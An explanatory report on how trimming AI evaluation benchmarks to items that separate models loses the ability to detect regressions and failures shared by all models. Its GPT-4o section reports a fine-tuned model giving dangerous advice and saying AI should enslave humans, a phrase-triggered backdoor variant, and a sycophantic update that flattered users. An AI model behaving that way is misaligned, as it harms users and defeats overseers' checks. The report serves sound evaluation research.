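How well a short test works also depends on the score it is meant to reproduce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with one that rewards answering harmless ones. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, so the differences between models partly cancelled out in the average, and 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking with a correlation of only 0.79. When they reversed the third score so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96.

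### Why a check on rankings misses the lost items

Suppose a benchmark has N items. The whole panel passes U of them and fails V, and the remaining K split the panel. If a model passes T of the K split items, its full score is

F = (U + T) / N

Its score on the short test that contains only the split items is t = T / K. Substituting T = Kt gives

F = U/N + (K/N) × t

Because U, K and N are the same for every model in the panel, the full score equals the short score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The two tests therefore rank the models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1, whatever the dropped items contained. This also holds for items that every model fails, because V appears only as part of N.

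Predicting the full score instead of the ranking doesn't reveal the loss either. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, all 20 models passed 600, failed 100 and split on 300, so the formula becomes F = 0.6 + 0.3t. Model A passed 70% of the split items, so its predicted score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, or 81%, which is its exact score on the full set. Fitting a line to the panel's results recovers these two constants and so predicts every panel score without error.

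The formula can be wrong only if a new model fails items that every panel model passed or passes items that every panel model failed. If it fails r items of the first kind and passes g of the second, its true score is (U − r + g + T) / N, so the prediction is off by (r − g) / N. For example, if the model passes 210 of the split items but fails 30 of the all-pass items, the formula gives 81% when the true score is 78%. If it also passes 30 of the all-fail items, the prediction is correct, even though the model differs from the panel's unanimous result on 60 items.

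Holding models back could expose such errors only if researchers decide which items are unanimous without looking at those models' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed the unanimous items before splitting the panel, so every held-out model had given the same result as all the others on those items, which makes r and g zero by construction. A stricter check would use only the calibration models to decide which items to drop, then score the held-out models on all items. Even that might show little if the measure is a ranking, because 30 new failures out of 1,000 items change a model's score by three percentage points, and often no other model's score is that close.

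Ling and colleagues define compression as getting close to the full result at a lower cost, so the loss does not count against it. By that definition, an item that adds the same constant to every score only adds to the cost.

### Models unlike the panel

Both safety studies caution against relying on the chosen items to evaluate other models. Spagliardi and colleagues write that difficulty and discrimination "should not be interpreted as intrinsic properties of the items themselves", because they depend on the models tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results do not show that "the same items will remain informative for future models". Yet Spagliardi and colleagues also recommend fixed short tests for repeated evaluations as model families evolve. Their experiments give limited support for this, because they drew the held-out models at random from the same pool as the others rather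 than testing on later models.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested a case closer to the release of a better model. They used seven capability benchmarks from a public leaderboard with 448 models. For each benchmark, they chose 10% of the questions using 30 calibration models from the weaker half, then predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. For comparison, they ran the same methods with calibration models from the whole range.

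| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Rank correlation, similar models | Rank correlation, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own selection method | 1.93 | 11.36 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| An IRT method with clustering | 2.35 | 4.28 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Random questions, simple average | 3.54 | 3.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Random questions, corrected prediction | 3.02 | 3.57 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

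The method with the lowest error on similar models had six times that error on stronger ones. Random questions did about as well on the stronger models as on similar ones, and beat every method that had chosen its questions by the weaker models' results. Only one method had a lower error than a simple average of the results on random questions, and it also starts with a random sample. It uses the sample to learn how the new model's results relate to those of older models, predicts the new model's results on the remaining questions, and then uses the same sample to correct the prediction.

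The likely reason is that the method mostly picks questions of medium difficulty for the calibration models, as Bowyer and colleagues found. A much stronger model may pass them all and a much weaker one may fail them all, so they advise against using the short tests on such models. The method handled unfamiliar models much better than stronger ones. When a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, was left out of calibration, its error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92.

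These tests measured capability, and safety results may not follow the same pattern, since a more capable model is not always safer. But the reason for the failure would apply to any test on which new models do much better or worse than the panel.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a selection of whole benchmarks can last for some time. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, Ok, Kang and Lee (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. They chose five of 14 benchmarks using the results of the 132 oldest models on a leaderboard, then kept the same five as they added newer models, for a total of 203. The ranking on the five benchmarks kept a correlation of about 0.99 with the ranking on all 14. But each of the five kept all its items, so the study gives little evidence about how long a selection of single items lasts.

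Ok and colleagues also treat the two kinds of unanimous item differently. When they clean the data, they drop items that all 30 models in their panel answer correctly but keep those that all 30 get wrong, because later models may solve them. A later stage ranks items largely by variance, so it may remove these hard items. To make up for this, they released a separate set of 1,653 items that are hard for every current model family. But an item needs an average score of at least 0.10 across the panel to be included in this set, which excludes any item that every model fails completely.

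### When the best models tie

An evaluator who chooses items because they separate current models will eventually want to replace whole benchmarks that no longer do so. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found signs of saturation in nearly half, more often in the older ones. Keeping the questions private made little difference to saturation, but having experts put the benchmark together seemed to reduce it.

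They measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For a benchmark with 10,000 items on which the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 97%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.81, which they class as high. The index would also be 0.81 if the best model scored 3% and the fifth-best 2%.

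On a safety benchmark, uniformly high scores and uniformly low scores call for opposite reactions. If the items are sound, five models that respond safely 97% or 98% of the time have achieved what developers wanted, while five that do so 2% or 3% of the time need urgent attention. Akhtar and colleagues say that a cluster of low scores should not be taken to mean that the task is solved, and add in a footnote that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean it is. Their index is a good reason to stop using a benchmark to rank the leading models, but not to stop checking whether the next model still does what the current ones do.

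Ling and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers release updated versions of established benchmarks without "flawed, redundant, overly easy, or weakly discriminating items". Any benchmark should drop its flawed items. Removing the easy and weakly discriminating ones makes sense for their stated purpose of separating stronger models at lower cost. They also propose that developers make new benchmarks compact before release. This would save the most money, but it would remove a safeguard, because nobody could go back to old results on items that were never published.

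### Building a test from questions that models fail

Developers can also build a new benchmark from questions that current models get wrong, instead of trimming an old one. An early example is *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which people wrote short texts to fool a model that judged whether one statement follows from another. Each question was supposed to mislead the model but not another person. The work showed that people without special training could be very good at finding a model's weaknesses.

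Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, used the results of current models to select questions that test expert knowledge. Contributors wrote difficult academic questions, and the organisers tried each one on several leading models. Only questions that the models failed went on to human review, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some questions also got through because their answer keys were wrong.

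Similarly, OpenAI's recent system cards, the reports that accompany its models, include safety tests called "production benchmarks". These are challenging conversations that resemble real use, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

A test set made up of questions that one model failed is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and 30 of those failures are the same. A developer keeps only the 100 questions that A failed. A then scores 0% on the new test and B scores 70%, although both score 90% on the full 1,000. The new test includes all of A's mistakes but only the 30 of B's that A also made. If the developer had kept the questions that B failed instead, the scores would be reversed.

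Chance adds to the bias. Suppose A always passes 860 of the 1,000 questions, never passes 60, and passes the other 80 half the time. In one run it fails about 60 + 40 = 100 questions, which become the new test. If the developer runs the same model again, it will pass about 20 of the 40 questions it had failed by bad luck, and its score will rise from 0% to about 20%. A new version that is no better than A would show the same apparent improvement. The developer can avoid this part of the bias by running A again on the chosen questions and using only the new results, but the 70% for B would still be misleading.

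In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing benchmarks. They used each model in turn as the "adversary". They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more dropped out. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half the questions.

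The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one benchmark, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, partly because their scores were now so close that a few questions could reorder them. The filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, but the bias comes from the selection, so better models would not remove it. Phang and colleagues do not reject the approach, but they ask researchers to keep these problems in mind when comparing models.

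Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. This practice rewards models that are "different without being better". A new model can score highest by making different mistakes from the model used to select the questions, because the test leaves out the questions that would reveal them. A developer could exploit this by training on different data from the selecting model's.

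Hard questions are useful in practice because a test made up mostly of easy items needs a very large number of them to rank good models reliably. A few thousand questions are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

They also object that a test made from a model's failures can leave out skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered. If a developer replaces an old safety benchmark with such a test, the new test won't check the requests that models learned to handle years ago. A test built from questions that every model fails keeps items that a filter for ranking would remove, but both methods remove the items that every model passes.

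## Items every model passes and the detection of regressions

Many of the items that can reveal a regression are items that every current model passes, and a filter that keeps only items that separate models removes them. Someone checking for a regression wants to know how often the new version fails. Item response theory measures how much an item reveals about ability, so the fact that these items carry almost no information by that measure doesn't justify removing them from a regression check.

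### Two kinds of information in one answer

How much information an answer carries depends on the quantity someone wants to estimate. The formula for ability, a²P(1 − P), came from squaring the slope of the pass rate against ability and dividing by the variance of the result, P(1 − P). When the quantity is the pass rate itself, the slope is simply 1, so

information about the pass rate = 1 / [P(1 − P)]

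If a is 1, the two quantities are reciprocals, so an item that is nearly useless for estimating ability is excellent for estimating a pass rate.

| Pass rate | Information about ability (a = 1) | Information about the pass rate | Standard error of the pass rate after 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 4 | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 0.090 | 11 | 1.2 points |
| 98% | 0.020 | 51 | 0.6 points |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.1 points |

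If an evaluator runs an unchanged model twice, an item that the model passes half the time will give different results half the time, so 300 such items produce about 150 changed results. On 600 items that the model passes 99.9% of the time, only about one result changes. A dozen new failures would therefore be hard to detect among the first set of items but obvious among the second.

A split item that model A always passes and model B always fails catches a regression in A just as well as an item every model passes. But items every model passes can make up most of the items A passes, as 600 of 810 did in the earlier example.

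### Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 2%

Suppose A's old version fails 0.1% of its runs on those 600 items and the new version fails 2%. If the developer runs each item once, the old version should produce 0.6 failures on average and the new one 12. An alarm set at five failures would catch the regression 99.3% of the time, and an unchanged model would set it off about once in 2,500 rounds. An alarm set at one failure would be a poor choice, because an unchanged model would set it off 45% of the time.

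The developer has to count these failures separately, because in the total score the regression would look like ordinary noise. Eleven or twelve extra failures lower the score on all 1,000 items by only about 1.1 percentage points. If A has a 70% chance of passing each of the 300 split items, the difference between the number it passes in two rounds of testing has a standard deviation of about 11 items, even when the model hasn't changed.

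The same drop of 1.9 points is much harder to detect on items near a 50% pass rate. Suppose the developer knows the old rate, accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. To detect a fall from 99.9% to 98%, 150 runs are enough, with an alarm at two failures. To detect a fall from 50% to 48.1%, the developer needs about 4,300. The usual approximation for the second case is

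n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old pass rate and p₁ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.481, the top of the fraction is about 1.54 and the bottom is 0.00036. For the first case the approximation is too rough, because the expected number of failures is so small, so the figure of 150 comes from the exact binomial probabilities.

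These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they may not be. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents warns that leftover files or memory shortages can make many runs fail together. An outage in the marking model could also produce 12 failures at once. After an alarm, the developer should read the failed responses and rerun those items several times. An item that failed by rare bad luck will usually pass every rerun, while one that tests a broken behaviour will keep failing.

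Twelve failures can also come from 12 items about a single behaviour, such as writing fake messages from a bank, with no change on the other 588. The choice of which items to keep then matters more. If the developer had kept a random sample of 50 of the 600 items, there would be a 35% chance that it included none of the 12. Random sampling estimates overall scores well, but it can miss a small group of related items entirely.

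### A general decline or one broken behaviour

The comparison so far assumed the same drop in pass rate on both kinds of item. If a model becomes worse by moving down the IRT ability scale, the drops differ. Suppose that all items have a discrimination of 1 and the model's ability falls by half a unit. Its pass rate falls from 50% to 38% on one item, but only from 99.9% to about 99.84% on another. The developer would need far more runs to notice the second drop.

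| Change in the model | Runs needed on items near 50% | Runs needed on items near 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate falls by 1.9 points | about 4,300 | about 150 |
| Ability falls by half a unit | about 100 | about 17,700 |

Split items are therefore much better at detecting a general decline, and an evaluator who expected only this kind of change would be right to prefer them. For the failure rate on the easy items to rise from 0.1% to 2%, ability would have to fall by about three units, which would also lower the pass rate on the medium items from 50% to about 5%.

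All-pass items are more useful when a model changes in a way that a single scale cannot describe, such as losing one behaviour and keeping the rest. To reduce complaints about refusals of harmless requests, a developer might train a model to refuse less often and find that it now also answers one kind of harmful request it used to decline. Its results on difficult items could stay the same or even improve. Under an IRT model, the new failures would count as unlikely accidents, because a test-taker with such high ability should hardly ever fail such easy items. An evaluator who looks only at the ability estimate may therefore overlook the change.

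A developer does not know in advance whether the next version will regress on items near its estimated ability or on items every model passes, which is a reason to keep both. An adaptive test that chooses items near the model's estimated ability is suited to detecting the first kind of regression but would miss nearly all of the second.

### Measuring the old failure rate again

The old version's 0.1% failure rate can't come from the results the evaluator used to label the items. The all-pass items have a failure rate of exactly zero on those results, because any item with a failure would have received a different label. Models passed some of these items partly by luck, so the failure rate will rise slightly on a second round even if the models are unchanged.

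Suppose there are 500 items that no model ever fails and 122 that each of the 20 models fails 1% of the time. As calculated earlier, about 82% of the 122, or 100 items, will have no failures in the first round. The evaluator then has 600 all-pass items and a record of 12,000 runs without a failure. But if one of the same models takes the 600 items again, it should fail one on average and has a 63% chance of failing at least one. An evaluator who concluded from the record that any failure was a regression would raise a false alarm more often than not. If the alarm required at least five failures, the chance of a false alarm would be about 0.3%.

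The bias is worse with a small panel. If three models each fail an item 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three pass it in a single round. A company that compares only three products could therefore label as all-pass many items that its models sometimes fail.

The evaluator can avoid this bias by settling the list of items first and then running the old version on it again to measure its failure rate. Any items the old version fails in this second run should stay on the list, because removing them would bring the bias back. It also helps to run both versions in the same week with the same marking rule and settings, because a change in any of these can look like a change in the model.

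Even a clean second round leaves some uncertainty. If a model passes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level is the value of q for which (1 − q)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n. After 600 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes, or five rounds of the 600 items. For a single item with 20 passes, the limit is 14%. The developer therefore learns much more about the average failure rate of a group of items than about the failure rate of any one item.

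### What happened when researchers cut software tests

Programmers had the same problem long before AI developers. They rerun a program's tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. When the program works, every test passes, so a filter that removed tests whose results don't vary would delete the entire suite. Researchers have instead studied a more careful method called *test-suite reduction*. A tool records which parts of the program each test runs, then looks for a smaller set of tests that runs the same parts. Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether the smaller suite finds as many faults later on.

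Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*, asked whether shrinking a test set reduces the number of faults it finds if its coverage of the program stays the same. They planted faults by hand in common UNIX utilities, one per copy, then generated many random test sets and compared each with a minimal subset that had the same coverage. The smaller sets found nearly as many faults. A later study of software for a space application, *Test set size minimization and fault detection effectiveness* (1999), also found almost no loss in fault detection.

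Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (2002) reported the opposite result, from a series of experiments they began publishing in 1998. They also used C programs with planted faults but measured coverage differently, and they found that cutting a test suite can severely damage its ability to reveal faults. Heimdahl and George (2004), in *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, describe the two sets of results as difficult to reconcile. They ran their own experiment on a model of aircraft flight guidance software, using 100 faulty versions. Each version had one mistake of a kind the developers had really made, such as using the wrong variable or reversing a condition. For each full test suite they generated five reduced ones with the same coverage, so that one lucky selection would not decide the result. The reduced suites were much smaller but found fewer faults, and Heimdahl and George concluded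 that the reduction in size might not be worth the loss in fault detection.

Zhang, Marinov and colleagues (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction*. They used 19 versions of four Java programs, with test suites that the programs' developers had built up over the years, and found that the suites could be much shorter without a substantial loss.

All of these experiments used artificial faults, but Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) studied real ones in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*. They searched the test logs of 32 open-source Java projects and found 1,478 builds (attempts to assemble and test the program after a change) that had failed their tests. They went back to earlier points when all the tests passed, shortened the test suites with standard methods, and checked which later failures the shorter suites would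 have caught.

For example, a web framework called vraptor4 had 753 tests at one point, and the tool kept 334 of them. In one later build, the only test that failed was one the tool had removed, so developers with the reduced set would have seen no failure. In another build, nine tests failed, and the tool had kept only one of them. But all nine failed because of the same change in how the program looked up its text encoding, so the one remaining test would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

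Because nobody can inspect the cause of every failure, Shi and colleagues calculated the loss under several assumptions. The table gives the share of failed builds in which the shorter suite would have missed at least one fault, excluding builds in which only newly written tests failed. The first method kept the tests needed to run the same lines of code, and the second kept those needed to detect the same artificial faults.

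| Assumption about the failed tests in one build | Builds missed, same lines covered | Builds missed, same artificial faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| All failures have one cause | 26.1% | 12.1% |
| Failures in the same package share a cause | 27.4% | 13.2% |
| Failures in the same class share a cause | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| Every failure has its own cause | 52.2% | 35.5% |

On average, the first method kept 52% of the tests and the second kept 61%. So even on the most generous assumption, developers who used the first method to remove about half their tests would have missed about a quarter of these failed builds completely.

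When Shi and colleagues tested the first method's shortened suites on artificial faults at the time of the cut, the loss was only 2.7% of those faults, a figure not directly comparable with the table, which counts failed builds. This loss was a poor guide to future losses because it was only weakly related to how many failed builds a project missed later. The size of the cut was not a reliable guide either. The best predictor was how many failures the same short suite would have missed in the past, but even that explained at most 57% of the differences in later losses. Losses did not consistently grow with time, so a developer could not simply return to the full suite after a certain number of builds.

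AI evaluators who check a short test only against current results are in a similar position, since the regression they worry about has not happened yet. The comparison is imperfect because software tests mostly give the same result every time, unlike language models, and because the tools in these experiments chose tests by code coverage, which has no close equivalent for a language model. If anything, the second difference makes filtering for items that separate models look riskier, because dropping all-pass items can remove every item about a behaviour, whereas code coverage guarantees that some test still runs each line.

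Shi and colleagues also report a result that favours shorter suites. With perfect foresight, the developers could have kept about 20% of the tests and missed no failures, because the others never failed. Most all-pass items in an AI evaluation may likewise never catch a regression, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Instead of permanently removing tests, programmers can trace which parts of a program a change affects and run only the relevant tests. Shi, Yung and colleagues found in *Comparing and Combining Test-Suite Reduction and Regression Test Selection* that this approach ran fewer tests than permanent removal. Evaluators of language models mostly can't do this, because retraining can change weights throughout the network and nobody can yet list which responses will stay the same.

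### Keeping solved tasks in a regression suite

Anthropic's guide separates *capability evaluations*, which measure what a system can do well, from *regression evaluations*, which check whether it can still do everything it used to do. A capability evaluation should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. Once the pass rate is high, the tasks can "graduate" to a regression suite that the team runs continuously. The company behind Descript, a video editor, runs separate suites for the two purposes. A task that no longer separates models can therefore be dropped from the ranking but kept in the evaluation.

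The guide also defines a measure that suits this second job: pass^k, the chance that a model passes the same task k times in a row. If a model has a 75% chance of passing each run, its chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This measure matters for safety because a user who wants harmful help can ask many times. A model that declines a request 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of declining it 1,000 times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

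Anthropic's online academy gives a made-up example of a regression suite at an insurance company, where a coding agent based on Claude works on the customer website. A line in the agent's standing instructions forbids it to log the website's responses, because they may contain personal information. An engineer shortening the instructions removes the line, which looks unnecessary because other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal out of the logs. When the suite runs, the agent logs a whole response, including a free-text note with a customer's name and phone number. The insurer's privacy script passes the new code because nobody had marked that field as personal. Only one of the task's five checks fails, but that is enough to stop the change.

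On a normal night this task passes all its checks, so someone who chose tasks by how well they distinguish between agents would have had no reason to keep it. The academy recommends that developers add new tasks when the old ones stop distinguishing between models, and that they turn every incident in real use into a task that stays in the suite. A suite built this way will gradually fill with tasks that the current model passes.

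The example requires every task to pass, although the academy allows a lower threshold for suites of 20 to 50 tasks. A more reliable agent allows a stricter threshold. If the agent passes each of 50 tasks 99.9% of the time, requiring every task to pass causes a false alarm on 5% of nights. If it passes each task 99% of the time, false alarms occur on about 40% of nights, and engineers will soon start to ignore them.

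### Differences above 99.9%

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems and three small models to test whether models that score close to 100% are equally reliable. They turned each problem into a template in which they could change the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions. For each version, they had the model answer several times and took the most common answer.

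On one template, with 16 answers per question, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often. A set of 600 questions would almost never reveal this difference, since the expected numbers of failures are 0.15 and 0.37. To tell the models apart with the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, an evaluator would need about 41,000 questions for each model. A suite of a few hundred all-pass items can therefore detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%, but not a doubling of a very small rate.

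Small failure rates matter when many people use a model. An accuracy of 99.9% means 1,000 failures in a million requests, while 99.999%, the "five nines" of the title, means ten. Kim and colleagues note that GPT‑5.2 Thinking avoided violations on 99.9441% of OpenAI's internal safety tests, which would mean more than 500 violations in a million similar requests.

Estimating a failure rate p by random sampling with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² runs, or ten million for a rate of 0.001% and a standard error one tenth as large. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by using a pattern in the failures. On one template about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen's failures came from questions with the number 1 in a ratio of sugar to water, which led the model to convert between cups and teaspoons unnecessarily.

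Their method starts with random versions of a question, records which names and numbers occur in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it corrects for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to the versions it drew too often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling for the same precision, though the reduction was usually much smaller. If a round produces no failures, the method continues as before, so it helps little with an all-pass item until someone finds a version that a model fails.

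The results are about mathematics, and taking the most common of 16 answers hides occasional mistakes. If a model is wrong 30% of the time on a question, its most common answer would be wrong at most about 7% of the time. On a safety test, however, a user may need only one harmful response in 16. If safety failures cluster in a similar way, a model can keep passing an item with fixed wording while failing a slightly different request. In that case, evaluators who keep an all-pass item for regression testing would benefit from also keeping a range of variations on it.

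### Two regressions in GPT‑4o

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Betley and colleagues in 2025, describes a model that failed questions it used to pass. The researchers took GPT‑4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. In one, a user says they are bored, and in another, a user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.

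The original GPT‑4o never gave a misaligned answer to the eight main questions. The retrained model did so about 20% of the time, giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what an evaluator would see, since the researchers picked the eight main questions partly because the answers were interesting. When they trained the model on secure code instead, the problem did not appear.

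Ordinary chatbots would be expected to pass questions like these, so a filter that keeps only questions that separate models would probably drop them. Yet a small number of runs can detect the change. At a failure rate of 20%, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer, and at 6%, 50 runs have a 95% chance. The retrained model still refused most openly harmful requests, so an evaluation of only such requests could have missed most of the problem.

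Items that every model passes can still miss regressions. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have seen no regression.

OpenAI also had a regression in the same model, and keeping old items would not have prevented it. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that its pre-release tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's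 behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

The tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases did not include one for sycophancy, so there was none for the new version to fail. The company said it would add such tests to its release process. If later models pass them all, the tests will no longer help to rank models, but they could still show whether another update has brought the flattery back.

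## Items every model fails and the detection of shared failures

When every model in a panel fails an item, either the models share a weakness or the item is broken. A filter that keeps only items that some models pass and others fail removes both kinds, without anyone finding out which items were broken and which revealed a shared weakness.

### Why a shared failure is worse

When all models share a failure, a user gains nothing by switching models, just as a job applicant gains nothing by applying elsewhere if every company's software rejects them. Having a second model check the first one's responses may not help either.

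Suppose a model should decline 1,000 harmful requests but answers 50 of them, and a second model reviews its responses. The reviewer would answer 5% of the 1,000 requests, and it approves any response it would have given. It lets through 5% of the 50 harmful responses, or two or three, if the two models' failures are independent, and all 50 if both models fail on the same requests.

A ranking doesn't reveal failures that all models share, because items that every model fails don't affect the order. Attackers benefit from shared weaknesses, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported finding ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

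How much this matters depends on how often different models fail on the same items. Engineers faced the same question about ordinary software in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Some safety-critical systems use *N-version programming*, in which several programs written by different people do the same job and the system acts on the majority result. Its designers assumed that the programs would fail independently, so two would rarely be wrong at once.

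Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

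Six of the programs never failed, and every program was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when independent failures would have produced less than one such case in the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests.

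The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes but miss the common ones, because the common ones come from parts of the problem that most people find hard.

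In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson also suspected that the harder parts of the problem led to common faults, but they did not think an ambiguous specification had caused any of those in their experiment.

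Running several programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not one they all make.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

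Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so 20% is not an error rate, but it does show how little an applicant gains from applying to firms that use different models.

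Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They started from a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, so an observed 82% gives k = 0. The researchers refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

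The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even among models of equal accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen model in the test judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A developer who uses one model to check another therefore has to worry about shared mistakes even if the two come from different companies.

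Wrong answer keys could produce part of this pattern, because two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key are marked as making the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that answer correctly 60% of the time will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions both are marked wrong on, close to the 33% expected by chance. For two models that answer correctly 95% of the time, the figure is about 89%, because nearly all of those questions have wrong keys.

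*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether bad answer keys explain shared errors on a different task, in which 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. The average errors of two models on each item had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme items. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers in the key, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so most of the overlap on that task was not due to bad keys.

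The overlap between models' errors varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found much less overlap in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Among translations selected for differing unusually from human ones, 258 passages had an error from at least one of four models. Of these passages, 195 had an error from only one model, and one had errors from all four.

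All of these studies measured knowledge or skill, so they don't show whether models also share unsafe behaviour. Evaluators can find that out only by running the same safety items on many models and keeping the ones that all of them fail.

### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

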